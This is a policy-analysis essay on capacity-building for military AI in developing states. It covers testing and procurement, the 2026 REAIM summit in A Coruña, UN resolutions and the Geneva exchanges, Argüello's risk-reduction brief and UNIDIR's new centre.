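Legal-review training would teach military lawyers to ask whether commanders can use an AI system lawfully, what they must verify themselves, and when an update requires a new review. It would add almost no fighting power, although a competent review might clear a system the army would otherwise not have used. Insurgents would gain little from learning these questions. The training would make a difference only if the lawyers had the authority to reject a system.

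Procurement guidance would help the ministry demand test records, disclosure of faults found after the sale, and clear liability. It adds some military capability, because the army is more likely to get a system that works. Model contracts can be shared freely without giving anyone weapons, and a clause against resale could reduce the risk of the technology leaking.

Testing skills matter more on both counts. Imagine an area with 1,000 people, ten of them fighters. The system flags nine of the fighters, but also 5 per cent of the 990 civilians, or about 50 people. The supplier could truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy, even though about 50 of the 59 people flagged would be civilians. Engineers who know how to test the system would discover this before a commander relied on it. They could also help correct the errors, which would make the army more effective. If one defected, the insurgents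 could learn what the system misses.

Local data could reduce mistakes in a system trained on another country's roads, clothing and vehicles. Better recognition also adds considerable fighting power. Stolen recordings might expose informants, and a later government could use them to find its opponents. A ministry could keep a small test set in the country and give the supplier only the test results. This would limit the data's exposure but leave the supplier less able to improve the system.

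The risks vary most for hardware. Extra drones and field computers let the army watch more ground and act on more of the system's suggestions. Insurgents can also capture or buy this equipment. A server in the capital is harder to steal, but the army can switch it from testing to operations in an afternoon. A donor who wanted to support only testing could offer time at a regional test centre, where the state could check the system without acquiring the machines.

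## The 2026 summit in Spain and the move to the United Nations

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, some months later than planned. Eighty-five states attended, and 35 of them had endorsed the outcome text, the Pathways to Action, by the close. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40 endorsements three weeks later, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 by July. That is still well below the totals for the Call to Action and the Blueprint for Action. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the text, whereas at least one of them had endorsed the outcome text at each earlier summit.

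RSIS thinks that governments lost momentum during the delay and that quarrels between the United States and Europe, including one over Greenland, did further damage. It also treats endorsement as a measure of how far states will accept limits on military AI. This is only partly convincing, because some states said in the 2025 consultations that they could not endorse such texts without a national policy to check them against.

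Nine of the 45 are developing states in Africa, Latin America and Asia: Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Senegal, Chile, Ecuador, Panama, Pakistan and the Philippines. A few middle-income countries on Europe's edge, such as Albania and Armenia, also endorsed. Seven of the nine are in Africa and Latin America, the same number as endorsed the Call to Action from those regions in 2023. Rwanda, Tunisia, Zimbabwe and El Salvador endorsed the Call but are not on the Spanish list, while Ghana, Kenya, Senegal and Panama are new. Two rounds of regional consultations therefore brought no net gain in these regions, though they may have prevented a loss, since total support fell by 12 over the same period.

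### What the Pathways added and left out

REAIM adopted the Pathways as a non-binding text, like its predecessors. Paragraph 6 stresses the importance of capacity-building and calls for REAIM to help bridge gaps "between and within regions" in the ability to write policies and guidelines and to create the conditions for responsible design, testing and use. In Seoul the endorsers had named developing countries and said that help should let them take a full part in the talks, but paragraph 6 omits both points. A gap within a region could be between Singapore and a poorer neighbour, or between a well-equipped African army and one with no AI staff. This wording suits regional cooperation, but it no longer makes clear that rich countries should help poor ones.

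Paragraph 24 returns to developing countries and is more concrete than anything in the Blueprint. It lists regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs, directories of contact points and "technology cooperation", and it acknowledges "existing asymmetries" between states. "Technology cooperation" could mean a joint test range or the sale of a finished system, so the phrase is the closest a summit text has come to offering access to military technology.

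The A Coruña commitment is weaker than the one made in Seoul, though. The endorsers in Seoul "committed" to stronger cooperation on capacity-building, while those in A Coruña "invite" states, companies, universities and other organisations to act on all the recommendations, and set no budget or deadline.

Some of the other recommendations would help a small defence ministry at little cost. In paragraph 21, the endorsers encourage each state to name a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer, which would help governments where no ministry is clearly in charge. In paragraph 23, they suggest that states share their methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, partly through military academies, and arrange visits to centres of excellence. A lawyer in Accra could then adapt another country's checklist instead of writing a new one, unless that country treats it as secret.

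The summit also had before it the final report of the Global Commission on REAIM, the expert body that the Dutch government had launched in The Hague. The commission published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025 with five core recommendations. According to RSIS, the Pathways reflect two of them: grounding military AI in ethics and international law, and adopting national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life. The endorsers left out the other three:

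- a legally binding agreement to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control
- a permanent mechanism for dialogue
- a central network of experts to spread knowledge for capacity-building

Nuclear-armed states would have resisted the first. RSIS attributes the absence of the other two to cost, because states hesitate to create bodies they must keep funding. The hubs and contact directories in paragraph 24 could provide some of the same help as the network, but only where a region has someone to run them. A central network would have helped states whose neighbours are as short of experts as they are.

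The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), which runs the commission's secretariat, gives a more favourable account. It presents the mention of the report in the Pathways as proof that the commission contributed directly to policy (HCSS, 2026). Paragraph 4 does "take note" of the report, but diplomats can take note of a proposal without accepting it. HCSS also describes a closed-door roundtable in A Coruña on practical cooperation between defence institutions and research centres. It names seven governments as represented there, all from wealthy countries: France, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia.

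### Resolution 80/58 and the Geneva exchanges

Before the summit, the Netherlands and South Korea had secured a second General Assembly resolution on military AI. Resolution 80/58 passed on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, voted against this one, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that the US delegation objected to what it called an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

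In the resolution, states recognise the need to narrow AI divides between and within developed and developing countries, and connect this with cooperation and capacity-building. They also describe the life cycle of a military AI system broadly enough to include its sale, purchase and retirement, the stages at which most developing states will deal with it. The practical result was a three-day meeting for informal exchanges in Geneva, which UNODA was to organise. UNODA was then to send a factual summary to the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where every member state has a seat.

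The exchanges took place on 15–17 June 2026 and were open to all states, companies, academics and campaigners. This addressed one of the main complaints about REAIM, whose hosts choose whom to invite. Over 13 sessions, participants discussed topics ranging from the definition of military AI to nuclear command, including the gap in capacity between the leading military powers and other states. India, which has endorsed none of the three summit texts, called for equitable access to the technology. A state can therefore want what REAIM's supporters say they would like to share without endorsing REAIM's texts.

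Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that most states wanted a new, universal process at the United Nations. Many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state may join. Several wanted it to focus on a few subjects, such as the design of responsible systems or confidence-building measures, which make states less likely to misread one another.

The three largest military powers took very different positions. Russia attended and submitted a working paper. It accepted the idea of a dialogue but called the REAIM process "destructive" and described it as an attempt by a narrow group of countries to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else. Russia had its own grievance, since it was still not invited to REAIM, but some developing states had made a milder version of the same criticism in 2025. Russia proposed the UN Disarmament Commission as the forum, where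 decisions require consensus, so any state can block them. China supported a new UN process and accused the United States of overseeing its AI companies too weakly.

The United States stayed away from the meeting. Klare (2026) recounts in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that US forces had used an AI system called Maven to help identify targets in Iran only months before. Poorer states could therefore take part in the meeting, but they could not talk there with the country whose practice many of them wanted to discuss.

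A universal forum also requires more diplomatic work from its members than an annual summit does. Just Security warns of "process fatigue" after recent UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space, and says states of all sizes already struggle to follow them properly. A foreign ministry with two disarmament diplomats gains the right to speak in the new process but may have nobody to send. Moving the debate to the United Nations therefore makes the capacity to take part more valuable and harder for small states to build.

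### What the General Assembly decided in autumn 2026

The First Committee adopted a third resolution on military AI on 30 October 2026, with 171 states in favour. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's website, reports that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. The talks will therefore continue, as almost everyone in Geneva had wanted, but their name is vaguer than "open-ended working group", the format many had asked for.

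The committee also passed a Chinese resolution on peaceful uses of technology. In Yicai's Chinese business news report *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that the resolution upholds developing countries' right to use technology peacefully and urges states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations. CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026) reported that the full General Assembly had adopted it by early December. China had already used its 2024 resolution to defend access to civilian AI. The new resolution again gives developing states an argument against export controls, but not against controls on technology that an army wants to buy for fighting.

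States continued to address autonomous weapons separately. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports wide support for a resolution in the same session. Then, on 21 November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument. Nearly 100 countries had supported negotiations on a legally binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), but the agreement does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding. Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing".

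### The objection from binding limits

Many campaigners fear that governments will offer training and guidance in place of law. Three who share this fear, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta of the rights organisations ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, attended the Geneva exchanges. In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (2026), they argue that delegates mostly treated human rights as an ethical consideration, although human rights law is binding and continues to apply in war. In their view, ethical principles can inform the use of military AI but cannot replace legal duties.

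Their main example is data. Military systems often rely on face images, records of people's movements and intercepted communications. Delegates discussed whether such data might be biased, but rarely whether the state had a lawful basis for collecting it. This matters for capacity-building because developing states ask for better local data. A donor might help an army photograph a border population so that the army's recognition software makes fewer mistakes. The software may well become more accurate, but the army would also acquire a register of faces that it had no right to compile. Training in weapons law alone would not necessarily reveal this problem.

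Joris and colleagues also note that participants in the exchanges gave little attention to the companies that supply the models, cloud services and maintenance, and that Israel, like the United States, took no active part. They criticise soft ethical guidance rather than training itself, but the argument also applies to training, because a course for officials in Dakar does not limit an army that already fields these systems and has decided how to use them.

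How much weight this deserves depends on whether capacity-building actually replaces binding rules. The talks on autonomous weapons suggest that the main obstacle to such rules is opposition from large arms producers. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the diluted result to opposition from producers such as the United States and Russia, and Klare found Russia's representative in Geneva "adamantly opposed" to binding measures. Holding fewer capacity-building workshops would not have led either government to accept a ban. A more realistic danger is that capacity-building competes for diplomats' time. They could fill the agenda of a structured dialogue with good practices, on which everyone agrees, and postpone the argument about limits for another year.

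Human rights lawyers could also teach some of the courses. In 2024, the General Assembly called on states to refrain from using AI that cannot comply with human rights law, and officials who know this are better able to demand limits at home and abroad. Including these lawyers would answer the complaint about what trainers teach, but it would place no new limits on the strongest armies.

### Argüello's case for capacity-building as risk reduction

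Irma Argüello told the exchanges on 16 June that capacity-building is a way to make military AI less dangerous. *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026) starts with the risks of going without it. States that do not understand what they are buying, or what their neighbours have deployed, can mistake an accident for an attack or become dependent on a supplier without noticing. Even states that distrust each other have reason to cooperate, because all of them suffer if a malfunction starts a crisis.

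The brief lists nine capacities, nearly all of them for governing. The first six are a shared vocabulary, knowledge of the law, and the ability to assess systems, buy them, supervise them and assign responsibility for them. The other three concern what happens when things go wrong. A state should be able to identify outcomes it would never accept, respond to incidents, and suspend or retire a system safely.

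In the earlier example of a lower-income state that buys software to suggest targets, Argüello's approach would have the ministry ask which country's laws bind the supplier, who can change the software remotely, and whether the system would still work if the supplier cut off its cloud service. The ministry would keep an inventory of models, data and updates so that it could reconstruct a failure. When it retired the system, it would revoke passwords and delete data to prevent their reuse. A ministry that skipped these steps might discover during a war that a foreign government could switch off its software.

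Argüello also proposes that "governance capacity should precede operational capacity." Donors would first help a state evaluate and supervise AI, and only later make it easier for the state to obtain sensitive systems. This is the most useful idea in the brief because it separates help that carries little risk of spreading military AI from help that carries more. The political problem is that someone must decide when a state is ready, and governments that oppose conditions on access, such as Indonesia's, might see the rule as a new export control. The rule works better as a guide to what donors should fund first than as a test that only poor countries have to pass.

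Argüello's evidence is mostly an analogy with nuclear risk. States that distrusted each other still developed nuclear inventories, peer reviews, incident reporting and emergency plans, and Argüello recommends military versions of each. However, many of those nuclear practices rest on treaties and inspections, and Argüello accepts that inspectors may never have similar access to military AI. This is an important weakness in the comparison. If anything, nuclear history suggests that technical help and binding limits work well together, with advisers helping states meet obligations that inspectors then check. The brief also offers no cases in which better-trained ministries had fewer accidents with AI. Its argument is plausible for states that buy AI systems, but less so for powers that build their own and already have staff who understand them.

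### What has been delivered

UNIDIR launched its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, the most substantial new institution, on 17 June, during the exchanges. The centre combines research, dialogue and capacity-building, and is meant to be permanent. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said that all five major nuclear powers had contributed funds, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report. The donors thus include the United States and Russia, which both voted against resolution 80/58. Both governments appear willing to fund the study of military AI while rejecting UN rules on it, perhaps because a centre cannot bind them.

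Geiss announced that the centre would open a forum on 22 October for governments, companies, researchers and others from around the world, but was vague about what the forum would do. Two related projects have clearer aims. One will draw up guidelines for companies that make military AI. This responds to part of the human rights groups' complaint, but the guidelines will be voluntary. The other will study how armed groups misuse AI, a worry that African states in particular had raised in the consultations.

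Governments without a national policy can now use UNIDIR's *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI in Security* (2026), published on 19 October. The guidelines cover the technical, legal and political questions that governments should settle in a strategy for security and defence. States had said they needed such guidance, and ministries can use it without getting a grant or travelling abroad. It will help most where officials already have the time and authority to write a strategy, and ministries whose officials have neither will also need staff.

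Donors can easily list these outputs, but establishing their effects is much harder. Cyber security is a natural place to look for evidence because states have discussed norms and trained one another in that field for longer. UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026) draws on that history for lessons about cooperation, accountability and confidence-building in future talks on military AI. Those lessons concern how states reach and apply common norms. The debate has little evidence about training itself beyond the approval that many Latin American and Caribbean governments expressed in 2024 for the cyber programmes of the Organization of American States.

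Recipients' approval is limited evidence that training works, since they might equally have enjoyed a course that changed nothing. Cyber training is also an imperfect comparison, because much of it helps a state protect its own networks, whereas a course on military AI may help it select targets. A better test would be to follow ministries for several years after training and record whether they carried out more legal reviews, obtained better contracts or rejected faulty systems.

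During the Geneva meetings, Kenya said that it would hold the fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027. In February it had been unclear whether there would be another summit, and RSIS had argued that any future one should focus less on outcome documents and more on putting safeguards into practice. Now that the United Nations offers a universal forum, Just Security suggests that the hosts could make the summit useful by giving countries of the Global South better access to the companies that develop the technology. Officials who will soon have to buy from those companies could use that access to ask for test records before they sign a contract.
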